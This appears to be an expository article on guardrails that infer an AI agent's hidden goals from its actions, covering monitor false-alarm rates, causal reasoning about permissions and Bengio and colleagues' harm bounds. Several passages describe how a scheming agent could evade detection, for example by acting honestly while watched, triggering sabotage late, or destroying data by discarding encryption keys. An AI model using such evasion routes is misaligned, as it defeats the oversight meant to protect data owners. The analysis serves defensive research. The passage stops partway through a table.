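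Most flags can be wrong even when hostile runs are much more common than 1 in 10,000. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people read records of AI research assignments and estimated the probability of sabotage. If an estimate of 50% or more counts as a flag, auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 assignments were sabotaged, there would be about 55 true flags and 3,435 false ones, so only 1.6% of flags would be right. A flag was about 1.6 times as probable for a sabotaged assignment as for an honest one, so it provides less than half a nat of evidence. Raising the threshold to 70% didn't help much, as auditors still flagged 12 sabotaged assignments and 10 honest ones.

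*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one automatic detector ranked an attacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time. But with 2% of runs attacked and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With 0.1% attacked, its precision, the share of alerts that were true, was 0.4%. Precision also depended on the harmless runs. With 2% attacked, it was 11.7% when the harmless runs were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard to tell from attacks. A company whose honest agents routinely change backups and permissions should therefore expect lower precision than one whose agents write marketing copy.

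A monitor that checks every step of a long trajectory has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it did so on 1% of steps, independently, it would interrupt 84% of honest runs of 184 steps. In practice false alarms cluster, so fewer runs are affected. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of agents recruited to leak information, calculates that a false-alarm rate of 5% per call to the model would flag about 69% of episodes at least once if the calls were independent. The actual figure was 59%. To limit how many honest runs the monitor stops, a developer has to base its threshold on the false-alarm rate for whole runs.

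Sadhuka and colleagues do set such a limit on false alarms. If the likelihood ratio is exact, Ville's inequality guarantees that it will exceed 100 in at most 1% of the runs a monitor should leave alone, however long those runs last. But the calculation with a million trajectories already assumed a 1% false-alarm rate, so limiting false alarms does not make a particular alarm likely to be right.

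An alarm that is right 1% of the time can still show a human reviewer where to look, because it raises the probability of hostility about a hundredfold.

### Goals that predict the same actions

More evidence helps only if the two goals predict different behaviour. If each action so far was equally likely under both goals, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior stays at the prior, however long the record is. Sadhuka and colleagues note the same limit for their method: if the verifier's scores follow the same distribution in successful and failed runs, no test based on them can do better than guessing.

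An agent whose goal is to "tidy until step 40, then destroy the backups" behaves exactly like an honest tidier until step 40. If this goal is initially 1,000 times less likely than honest tidying, it is still 1,000 times less likely after 39 ordinary steps. Those steps can't distinguish the two goals, though they may rule out others, such as destroying the data at once.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pair of theories in their 2024 paper. Under the first, a safety record is marked when harm has occurred, and under the second, when someone has recorded harm. The two theories agree as long as the recording works, so the ratio of their probabilities does not change. Only a recording failure, such as one caused by an agent's tampering, could distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a guardrail should continue to consider both theories and treat the first act of tampering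 as a harm in itself.

A long clean record is evidence against some hidden goals. If an agent would turn destructive at random in one job out of 100, its chance of completing 300 jobs without incident would be about 5%, so 300 clean jobs would reduce the odds of that goal relative to honesty by a factor of about 20. But if the agent would turn destructive only once all the backups had expired, clean jobs completed while any backups still existed would provide no evidence against that goal.

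*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a general version of this result for models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in testing and common in use. If the condition is expected to occur only a handful of times across all the tests, no evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate how risky the model will be in use.

An agent that expects someone to check its actions has reason to act as an honest agent would, whatever its goal. The more closely it does so, the less evidence each step provides. If the average evidence per step fell from 0.05 nats to 0.005, raising a prior of 1 in 10,000 to even odds would take about 1,840 steps instead of 184. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a model can recognise an evaluation and adapt to it, no number of further samples from that evaluation can,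 in general, establish the model's real aims. It concludes that evaluators also need evidence from inside the model.

### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Even an agent with a known goal can be hard to predict if the observer doesn't know what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in situations where nobody has seen it act.

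Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a structural causal model, a set of variables with a rule for how each one depends on the others and on unobserved factors. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, including the utility, but not the model. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched it.

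Someone then forces a variable in the environment to take a fixed value $z$. An agent is "weakly predictable" if the observer can rule out at least one decision because another is better in every model that fits the observations. It is "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition. In the simplest case, the utility $Y$ is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and the agent has no other information about its situation. The observer can then rule out decision $d^*$ in favour of $d$ only if

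$$P_d(z, Y=1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y=0) > 1$$

The first term is the probability, in the original environment, that the variable has the value $z$ and the result is good when the agent chooses $d$. The second is the probability that the variable has the value $z$ and the result is bad when the agent chooses $d^*$. If the condition fails, two models fit all the observations, but a different decision is better in each.

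This condition is hard to meet. If the agent's decision does not affect the variable, neither term can exceed the probability of $z$, so the sum can exceed 1 only if $z$ holds more than half the time. But the situations that matter most for a guardrail, such as an account whose backups have all expired, are usually rare in the record.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem using an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, two of which have healthy blood pressure. The system has correctly learned that treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

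Nobody has seen how the other three types respond to treatment when their blood pressure is healthy, so models that fit the existing data perfectly can disagree about them. In one such model, treatment 1 would now work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, so a system with that model would choose treatment 1. In another, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so the system would choose treatment 0. More data from the original patients would not reveal which model the system has.

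The data narrow the possibilities. In the system's own estimate, treatment 1's success rate could be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than treatment 0's to 80 points higher. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range further. But if the agent knows that something about a variable has changed and the observer does not know how it changed, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

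The case closest to a hidden goal is one in which the system pursues something other than the utility the observer can see. If a good visible result is also good by the system's own standard at least 90% of the time, the guaranteed limits loosen, and treatment 1 could look up to 64 points worse than treatment 0 instead of 40. If the observer knows nothing about how the two standards are related, behaviour provides no limit.

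These worst-case results show which models the observations cannot exclude. A harm predictor could still assign one of these models a much higher probability than another, but the difference would have to come from its prior or from evidence other than the agent's actions, because both models predict the recorded behaviour equally well.

### Whether intention shows in time

Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on Scientist AI, are more hopeful about detecting intention. As mentioned earlier, the statistical sign of intention is behaviour that reliably produces an outcome unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. They compare such an outcome to a needle in a haystack, which a searcher can find reliably only with some signal of getting closer. Their argument concerns their own predictor, but it also applies to a monitored agent.

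Such an outcome adds a large amount of evidence at once on the log-odds scale. Suppose an honest agent would make a company's data unrecoverable in one tidying job out of 100,000, and a destructive agent would almost always do so. Losing the data would then add 11.5 nats, enough to raise the probability of the destructive goal from 1 in 10,000 to about 91%.

The calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of how often unaimed behaviour would produce the same outcome. If carelessness destroyed the data in one job out of 200, the loss would be much weaker evidence of intent. Repetition helps only if the repeated events are independent. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot and wrongly approves harmful replies on 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that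 would make all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They say the figure is illustrative and their theorem does not assume independence. A single blind spot could cause all 10,000 errors. Similarly, a faulty script could delete the backups in 100 accounts without any agent having aimed to delete them.

When the signature appears also matters. The clearest evidence is the outcome itself, which comes too late for the first victim but could protect other companies that use the same agent. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 agent trajectories, treats timing as a separate part of a monitor's task. The monitor must stop the agent before the harm is irreversible, but not so early that it disrupts normal work.

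Some of the signature can appear before the damage if the harm requires several unusual preparations. In the storage account, a destructive agent takes all three preparatory steps 12% of the time and an honest agent 0.06% of the time. A plan that needs more of these steps leaves more evidence before the damage, but there may be none if the agent can do the harm with one command and permissions it already has.

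In experiments on simpler failures, waiting for more evidence delayed alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with monitors that raise an alarm as soon as one score falls below a fixed threshold. On mathematics problems, the simple monitors flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. E-valuator caught more of them, but much later. Part of the difference may come from measuring delay only on the solutions that a monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches errors that become visible late will look slower.

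A monitor can wait until the last line to flag a wrong solution without any damage being done, but flagging a deletion after it has run may be too late. Suppose a destructive agent needs 40 steps to reach the point of no return, and each step provides 0.05 nats of evidence that it is destructive. By then the evidence totals 2 nats, which raises a prior probability of 0.01% to about 0.07%. The guardrail must use that probability to decide whether to allow the next command.

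## From beliefs about goals to a probability of harm

The probability that an agent will do harm differs from the probability that it has a destructive goal, because a destructive agent may make a mistake or run out of time, and an honest one may delete the wrong archive. The harm predictor therefore has to estimate the probability of harm under each goal and average these estimates, weighting each by the probability of that goal.

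### Why the goal appears twice

Let $h$ be the history, $a$ the action the agent now proposes, and $H$ the event that the specified harm happens, whether at once or later. Then

$$P(H \mid h, a \text{ proposed}, a \text{ allowed}) = \sum_g P(g \mid h, a \text{ proposed})\; P(H \mid g, h, a \text{ carried out})$$

This applies the law of total probability, by which the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in every possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. The cases here are goals, which must not overlap and must cover every possibility. The phrase "carried out" appears in the second factor because the code runs any action that the agent proposes and the guardrail allows. The first factor omits the guardrail's permission because that decision gives no information about the agent's goal.

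The first factor uses the goal to explain what the agent has done so far, including the proposal itself. The second uses it to predict what the agent will do with whatever the action gives it. For example, permission to delete anything in the storage account deletes nothing by itself. Whether it leads to harm depends almost entirely on the agent's later commands, which depend on its goal.

A predictor that looked only at the immediate result would miss this. In their 2024 paper on harm bounds, Bengio and colleagues illustrate the probability of harm with a formula that looks one state ahead:

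$$P(H \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; P_{\text{harm}}(H \mid s')$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is a possible next state, and $P_{\text{harm}}$ is the probability that the next state is harmful. After the agent receives its permission, the next state is an account with all its files intact, so the formula would give a probability near zero unless somebody had defined the wider permission as a harm in itself. The paper gives this formula only as an example and allows others. It also allows a theory of the world to include the policy that produced the recorded behaviour, which a predictor needs to predict beyond the next state.

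To look further ahead, the predictor considers continuations, meaning possible records of everything the agent does and observes from now on. The second factor is the total probability of the continuations that contain the harm:

$$P(H \mid g, h, a \text{ carried out}) = \sum_{f \text{ contains } H} P(f \mid g, h, a \text{ carried out})$$

There are far too many continuations to list, so a real predictor would have to sample some or estimate the total directly. The continuations include the guardrail's own later decisions, so granting the permission is less dangerous if the guardrail would reliably stop a mass deletion than if nothing checked the agent again.

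### The storage account at a 5% limit

Suppose that an agent with the destructive goal and account-wide deletion rights would make the company's data unrecoverable with probability 0.6. The other 0.4 covers errors, interruptions and later refusals. An honest agent with the same rights would do so by accident with probability 0.001. Like the earlier figures, these are invented. After all three steps, the destructive goal has a probability of 0.167, so the probability of harm is

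$$0.167 \times 0.6 + 0.833 \times 0.001 \approx 0.101$$

Nearly all of the probability of harm comes from the possibility that the agent has the destructive goal, although the agent is probably honest. The result changes if the predictor uses less of the record.

| What the predictor uses | Probability of destructive goal | Probability of harm | Decision at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 16.7% | 10.1% | Refuse |
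| Only the request for deletion rights | 1.0% | 0.7% | Allow |
| Nothing, because it assumes an honest agent | 0% | 0.1% | Allow |

The rows differ only in the belief about the goal. The request and the harm probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001 are the same in each. With these numbers, a 5% limit on the probability of harm means refusing the request once the destructive goal is more than about 8% likely. The guardrail would then refuse many honest agents, because a refusal harms the company much less than losing its data would.

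### Observing a proposal and granting permission

When an agent takes an action under a guardrail, the agent has proposed the action and the guardrail has allowed it. The harm formula treats only the proposal as evidence about the agent's goal, because the guardrail observes the proposal but brings about the permission itself.

Statisticians write $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability of $y$ among cases where $x$ happened by itself, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ for its probability if somebody makes $x$ happen, which is called an intervention. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives the example of 500 batteries that technicians charged either slowly or fast. About 60% of the slowly charged batteries kept most of their capacity, but the technicians had used slow charging mainly on batteries from a newer production line, which last longer anyway. If they had charged all 500 slowly, the figure would have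 been about 53%. The observed figure is higher because a battery found on the slow charger was more likely to have come from the newer line, and charging every battery slowly would remove that connection.

A program can make a wrong inference if it treats its own actions as evidence in the same way as an expert's. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so seeing the expert choose box 1 shows that the prize is there. A program that has learned to imitate the expert, but has no information about where the prize is, picks a box at random. If it then treats its own pick as if the expert had made it, it assigns probability 1 to having found the prize, although the true probability is still one half.

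The remedy is for the program to treat data from outside as evidence and its own actions as interventions. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the choice and $o$ what follows. Then

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second line omits the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the evidence from the choice itself. What follows the choice still counts as evidence. As Ortega and colleagues put it, a system cannot learn from its own actions, only from their effects.

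In their 2026 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to treat its own released predictions this way. Adding $do(\cdot)$ to a question may change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. For example, publishing a price forecast may move the market tomorrow, but it cannot change why prices rose last year. The predictor could learn the notation from training examples, including small artificial situations in which a prediction affects the outcome it predicts.

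The paper states this rule for the predictor's own outputs. Applying it to a monitored agent is a further step, which depends on who produced each part of the event. The permission comes from the guardrail, so it is an intervention. The agent had its goal before the guardrail decided, so the goal belongs to the past and the permission should leave its probability unchanged. The proposal comes from the agent, which is outside the predictor, so it counts as evidence in full. In this notation, the harm formula is

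$$P(H \mid h, a, do(\text{allow})) = \sum_g P(g \mid h, a)\; P(H \mid g, h, a, do(\text{allow}))$$

Writing $do(a)$ for the whole event, as a planner does when comparing actions it might take itself, discards the evidence that the agent's choice gives a monitor about the agent's goals. The probability of the destructive goal would stay at the 2.0% it had reached before the request for deletion rights, and the probability of harm would be 1.3% instead of 10%. If the predictor made the same mistake at every step, the probability of the goal would stay at its prior of 0.1% and the probability of harm would be about 0.16%, however suspiciously the agent had behaved.

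The opposite mistake is to treat the permission as evidence. Suppose the predictor learned from old logs in which human reviewers made the decisions. The reviewers could call whoever had set the task, and they allowed 90% of requests from honest agents but only 10% of those from destructive ones, so permission in these logs is evidence that the agent is honest. A predictor that treated the guardrail's own permission the same way would cut the odds of the destructive goal by a factor of nine. The probability of harm would fall to 1.4%, and the guardrail would allow the request because allowed requests had usually been safe. But this time nobody has checked with whoever set the task, so the permission is not evidence that the agent is honest.

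Current language models can usually distinguish what happens when someone imposes an action from what happens when people choose it, if the question spells out the difference. Potash asked seven models what would happen if someone imposed a charging method, along with the simpler questions needed to work out the answer. In 68 of 70 comparisons, the model's direct answer closely matched the one calculated from its simpler answers. In the two exceptions, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 gave exactly the rate among batteries that the technicians had chosen to charge that way. One answered 67% when the correct answer was 60.5%, and the other answered 37.5% when it was 27.5%, though both had answered all the simpler questions correctly. But unlike an agent's logs, the questions came with complete tables and named the only factor that could mislead.

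The same formula gives the risk of refusing, with "refuse" in place of "allow". A destructive agent may find another route to its goal. If it succeeds 5% of the time after a refusal, and honest agents cause the harm as rarely as before, the probability of harm is about 0.9%. The probabilities of the goals are the same in both calculations because the agent made the same proposal. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose compares the two risks in log-odds and blocks a release that would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. Allowing the request for deletion rights raises them by about 2.5. The comparison leaves out danger that would exist whatever the guardrail did.

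### Whether naming the goals adds anything

An ideal predictor would not need a list of goals, because the correct probability of harm for any history and proposal already equals the sum over goals. It would not need a special design either. Ortega and colleagues note that when hidden variables govern a sequence, predicting the next item from the previous ones amounts to Bayesian prediction. A model that had learned to predict agents' records perfectly would therefore average over their goals implicitly.

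This objection is correct for ideal predictors, because the harm formula is an identity and so adds no information. But real predictors are imperfect, and naming goals explicitly may make their errors smaller or easier to notice.

Reasoning about goals may help a predictor anticipate harm from new kinds of plans. A predictor trained on past incidents may associate data loss with deletion. Suppose an agent instead encrypts the files with a new key and later discards the key. The record contains no deletion, and changing keys is good security practice. But a predictor that includes making the data unrecoverable among the agent's possible goals can infer that discarding the key would achieve that goal, even if no recorded incident happened that way.

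There is some evidence that one hidden quantity can predict a language model's behaviour across different situations. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from its answers to questions about probabilities, then uses that belief to predict its decisions. For highly capable models, the inferred belief accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their actions in all three domains tested. Less capable models' actions depended only weakly on their inferred beliefs. However, the study concerns beliefs, and nobody has shown that a hidden goal would be as easy to infer from a long record of tool use.

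Named goals also give a person something to check. An administrator can do little with a warning that includes only a 10% probability of harm. If the warning also includes the main concern, an attempt to make the data unrecoverable, and the strongest evidence for it, the shortened retention period, the administrator may know that the finance department asked for the shorter period last week. That would remove most of the evidence from the second step and lower the estimate. Named goals also let a guardrail be cautious about a particular goal, for example by refusing an action that would be disastrous under that goal even if the average risk is low.

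A predictor that names goals can also compare its direct estimate of the probability of harm with the sum over goals. Potash ran this kind of check on the seven language models. In one question, several sources had reported on whether a textile plant would close, and each source might be careful or careless. The model gave the probability that the plant would close, the probability that a particular source was careful, and the probability of closure if that source was careful and if it was careless. Each answer came from a separate call, so the model could not adjust one to fit another.

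The average gap between the two answers ranged from 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Near a 5% limit, the smaller gap would be the difference between 5% and about 5.4%, and the larger would be the difference between 5% and about 7%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the true probabilities in the test were all between 10% and 90%. The gaps nearly disappeared on the synthetic questions where every number was given. They were largest when the evidence was in words and the claim had several parts, which is closer to what a monitor faces.

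When the two answers differed by more than 0.5, the direct answer was on average about two to five times as far from the truth as when they differed by 0.1 or less. A guardrail could measure this gap on live requests without knowing the truth, and pass those with large gaps to a person. This check would miss any mistake that the predictor made in both answers.

But for every model, the sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer in fewer than half of cases (39% to 49%, depending on the model). When the two answers differed greatly, the sum was usually better for Gemini 3.8 Flash and usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Splitting a question into parts gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and an error in the probability of a hidden cause carries through to the sum. None of these models had received the training planned for Scientist AI, which would penalise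 inconsistencies between the two answers.

### Wrong goals and missing goals

The inferred goal may be wrong. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful. They collected 1,275 difficult requests, and annotators described in a sentence what each user actually wanted. The models learned to write down the user's intent before giving a verdict.

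In the most successful version, a judge model compared each stated intent with a human's description, and training rewarded close matches. This raised the average F1 score on five outside tests from 0.818 to 0.836. The baseline model also stated an intent but was rewarded only for the right format and verdict, so the gain came from making the stated intent accurate. In a separate experiment, small models learned from the reasoning of larger ones, and including the intent gave better results than reasoning alone in 9 of 12 pairings.

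On two sets of requests, most errors by a simpler version of the model were harmful requests that it called safe, often because the intent it stated repeated the user's cover story. A monitor could make the same mistake with an agent that describes its work as tidying, and its explanation and low estimate of harm would then be wrong too. In some other cases, the simpler model described a harmless intent accurately but still called the request harmful, apparently because of alarming words. These experiments covered single requests from users, whereas a harm predictor has to infer a goal from a long series of actions.

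Leaving a goal off the list distorts the harm estimate, though not always as badly as it distorts the probabilities of the other goals. In the storage account example, when the list included the careless goal of freeing space, the probabilities were about 69% for the careless goal, 26% for the honest one and 5% for the destructive one. If a careless agent would destroy important data with probability 0.2, adding the careless goal raises the estimated probability of harm from 10% to 17%.

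If the list then leaves out the destructive goal, the estimate falls only to about 14.5%, which still leads to a refusal under a 5% limit. The careless goal is an adequate substitute because it predicts similar actions and similar damage. If the list contains only the honest goal, there is no such substitute, and the estimate is 0.1%. A predictor can therefore be wrong about the agent's motive and still make the right decision, as long as its list includes some goal that leads to the same harm.

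Mathematical guarantees do not remove this problem, since the 2024 harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues also fail if the true theory is missing. Their 2025 paper compares the search for good theories to a visually impaired person looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, who may always have missed a peak. They suggest starting with all the theories that human scientists have already proposed. For a monitored agent, this would mean starting with the motives found in past cases of sabotage, fraud and accident, so that the predictor at least covers the goals people already know about.

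### How the Explainer would supply goals

In Scientist AI, a component called the Explainer would propose such hypotheses. It is a trained model that takes a question and generates a small set of statements that could help answer it. The statements are latent, meaning nobody has observed whether they are true. The Explainer only proposes them, and the predictor estimates how probable each one is.

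When the agent requests deletion rights, the question would be whether the company will lose its data if the guardrail allows the request. The Explainer might propose the statements "the agent is trying to make the data unrecoverable" and "the agent believes that the archive is unused". The predictor would estimate the probability that each statement is true, given the trajectory, and use those probabilities to randomly draw a true or false value for each. It would then estimate the probability of harm given those values. It would repeat this many times, perhaps with different statements, and average the estimates of harm. This average is a sampled version of the sum over goals, with beliefs included.

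The agent's own explanations would enter the same way. For every claim someone makes, the Explainer must include a statement that the claim is true. If the agent writes that it is shortening retention to cut costs, one latent statement is that cutting costs is the real reason. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to discover other causes of what people write, such as their intentions, instead of choosing from a list drawn up in advance. Goal recognition lacks a way to generate new goal hypotheses, and this goes some way towards providing it. However, the 2026 paper specifies what the Explainer must do and does not test one.

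A guardrail must also assess events that have not happened, so no one yet knows whether a claim that harm will follow is true. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio suggests asking about the probability of harm instead. The statement "the probability of harm is below 5%" is either true or false given the data and the prior, so training could in principle teach the predictor to judge it correctly.

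The statements are useful to a reviewer only if they actually support the estimate. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would discourage empty explanations, because a statement that did not support the conclusion would make the predictor's probabilities inconsistent, which the training objective penalises. They acknowledge that the predictor's internal workings might contain beliefs that never appear in words. Bengio also sees a risk that the meaning of the statements could drift during training. For example, "The agent is trying to make the data unrecoverable" might come to track whether the agent uses deletion commands. He has arguments against this but cannot completely rule it out, and he proposes tests that compare how the predictor and an ordinary language model use such statements.

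Sampling can also miss rare goals, even if the Explainer proposes them. If the destructive goal has a probability of 16.7%, about 17 of every 100 draws will select it. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that all 100 draws will miss it, in which case the estimate will be the same as if the Explainer had not proposed it. The predictor can avoid this by estimating the harm under each named goal separately and weighting the results, as the original formula does.

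## Acting on goals that are improbable but dangerous

The averaged estimate of harm weights each goal by its probability. When the agent in the storage account asks to shorten the retention period, the probability that its goal is destructive reaches 2.0%, and the average probability of harm is 1.3%. That average is correct across all agents that behave this way, but if this agent is destructive, the probability that it will do harm is 60%. A guardrail could instead act on the probability of harm under the most dangerous goal that is still credible.

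### A committee with one member who is right

In their 2024 paper on harm bounds, Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory about the world, and all the theories fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. The committee has to decide whether an action is safe, so each member estimates the probability that it will cause harm.

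Averaging the committee's estimates works well if most members agree with the one who is right. But if nine out of ten members put the probability of harm at 1%, and the tenth, who is right, puts it at 90%, the average is 9.9%, about a ninth of the true figure. The highest estimate can't be too low, because the correct member's estimate is among those compared. However, a committee that uses the highest estimate will sometimes give up a safe action because its most alarmed member is wrong.

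In practice, some theories are more credible than others, and for any action, someone can always invent a theory in which it leads to disaster. A usable rule therefore has to exclude far-fetched theories but keep the true one.

### A bound for independent observations

The paper's first rule selects the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm:

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_{\tau}\; P(\tau \mid D)\, P(H \mid x, \tau, D)$$

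Here $D$ is the data so far and $x$ is the situation together with the proposed action. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough independent observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability of harm under $\tilde\tau$.

The proof assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution, so the true theory's posterior eventually exceeds that of every other theory. From then on, a rival can have a larger product of posterior and predicted probability of harm only if it predicts more harm. For example, if the true theory has a posterior of 0.6 and predicts harm with probability 0.05, its product is 0.03. A rival with a posterior of 0.1 would have to predict harm with a probability above 0.3 to exceed that. The rule therefore eventually selects either the true theory or one that predicts more harm.

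The theorem does not specify how many observations would be enough. Its assumption also fails for a monitored agent, which adapts to the results of its earlier actions and to the guardrail's refusals.

### How far the true theory can fall

If the observations aren't independent, the true theory may never reach the top of the ranking, but its posterior is unlikely to fall close to zero. To show this, Bengio and colleagues track the inverse of that posterior, $W_t = 1/P(\tau^* \mid D_t)$, where $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $D_t$ the first $t$ observations. If the true theory generates the data, $W$ never increases on average from one step to the next, which makes it a supermartingale.

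The storage account can illustrate this. Suppose the agent really is destructive, and the destructive goal has a prior of 0.001, so $W$ starts at 1,000. A destructive agent lists the backups with probability 0.6 and an honest one with probability 0.3. If the agent lists them, the posterior roughly doubles and $W$ falls to 500.5. If it does something else, the posterior drops and $W$ rises to 1,749.25. The average over what a destructive agent would do is

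$$0.6 \times 500.5 + 0.4 \times 1749.25 = 1000$$

Misleading evidence moves $W$ further than accurate evidence does, but a destructive agent produces it less often, and the two effects cancel out.

Ville's inequality, which also limits false alarms in E-valuator, turns this into a guarantee about the whole record. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share whose price never rises on average. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever multiplying by 20, an investor could buy the share, wait for that moment and make a profit on average, which contradicts the assumption. In general, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

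$$P(\tau^* \mid D_t) \ge \delta\, P(\tau^*) \quad \text{for every } t$$

With a prior of 0.001 and $\delta = 0.05$, at most one destructive agent in 20 would ever push the posterior probability of the destructive goal below 0.00005, however long the record became.

No general result can do much better. The paper constructs a case with two theories in which the first observation has probability $\delta$ under the true theory and is certain under the other. The two theories make the same predictions from then on. If that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior falls to roughly $\delta$ times its prior and never recovers. A destructive agent could produce this pattern if it happened to start with a step that every honest agent takes, then kept acting as an honest agent would.

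### The highest estimate among credible theories

The simplest way to use this guarantee is to take the largest product of posterior and harm, then divide it by $\delta P(\tau^*)$ to allow for how far the truth's posterior may have fallen. With the same numbers, that means multiplying by 20,000. At the start of the storage job, the honest goal alone would give a bound of $0.999 \times 0.001 \times 20{,}000$, or about 20, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

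The stronger rule uses the posterior only to decide which theories to consider. It ranks them from most to least probable and keeps the theory in position $n$ if

$$P(\tau_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid D)$$

A theory stays in the set if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. When the list for the storage account included a careless goal, the probabilities after three steps were 69% for careless, 26% for honest and 5% for destructive. Their shares are 100%, 27% and 5%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the rule would drop the destructive goal, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ it would keep all three. The set is never empty because the top theory always qualifies. For any $\alpha$ above zero, the set is finite even if there are infinitely many theories.

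The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this maximum is at least as high as the true probability of harm, at every step and for every proposed action. By the previous result, the true theory's posterior always stays above $\alpha$ with that probability. The combined probability it is compared with cannot exceed 1, so the true theory stays in the set. The maximum therefore cannot be lower than the true theory's own estimate.

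### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that may be present or absent, and the agent can see which are present. An arm's average payout is the number of its present features that are on a hidden list, and each pull adds random noise. The agent starts by giving each of the 1,024 possible lists the same probability and updates these probabilities after every pull. It chooses arms by the Boltzmann rule, favouring those it expects to pay well.

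If a payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, which counts as a death. The researchers set the limit near the average payout of the best arm, so the most attractive arms are also the most dangerous. They wanted to imitate cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Episodes last up to 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

The experiment compared four guardrails, each of which blocks an arm if its estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a threshold. The first uses the rule for independent data, although the data here are not independent. The second uses the highest estimate in the credible set, the third averages over all the lists, and the fourth uses the true list, which would not be available in practice. If a guardrail blocks every arm, the episode ends.

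The cheating guardrail had almost no deaths at sufficiently low thresholds but many at a threshold of 0.1. Perfect knowledge of each step's risk does not prevent these deaths, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each would lead to an explosion 93% of the time. Limiting risk over the whole sequence addresses this problem. The averaging guardrail had no deaths at low thresholds but many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

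The results for the credible set depended strongly on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the set contained few lists, so the guardrail rarely refused an arm and deaths were frequent. The agent got more reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 early deaths began to reduce it. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail refused almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward, even at higher thresholds. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the credible set performed much like averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data was about as conservative as the credible set with a low $\alpha$.

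In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random with no refusals or deaths, and the researchers recorded how often the highest estimate in the set exceeded the true probability. For larger values of $\alpha$, it did so much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the safer arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of one half, the estimate was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large. Most actions in a normal job are safe, so a developer who tested a guardrail by counting how often it overestimated the danger could miss the same weakness.

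The experiment's setup favours the method, since the true list is always among the candidates and 1,024 lists are few enough for exact calculation. Even so, the experiment does not show that the credible set is better than averaging. A 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and lowering $\alpha$ brings the guardrail closer to refusing everything.

### The storage account under the cautious rule

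The paper does not apply its rule to agents' goals, but a goal hypothesis can replace a theory if it gives a probability for each action and for harm. The invented numbers from earlier can illustrate this. The destructive goal has a prior of 0.001, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.00005. Suppose that the probability of harm at every step is 0.6 under the destructive goal and 0.001 under the honest goal, and that the guardrail refuses anything above 5%.

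| Proposed action | Probability of destructive goal | Averaged harm | Highest harm, α = 0.01 | Highest harm, α just below 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the backups | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 60% |
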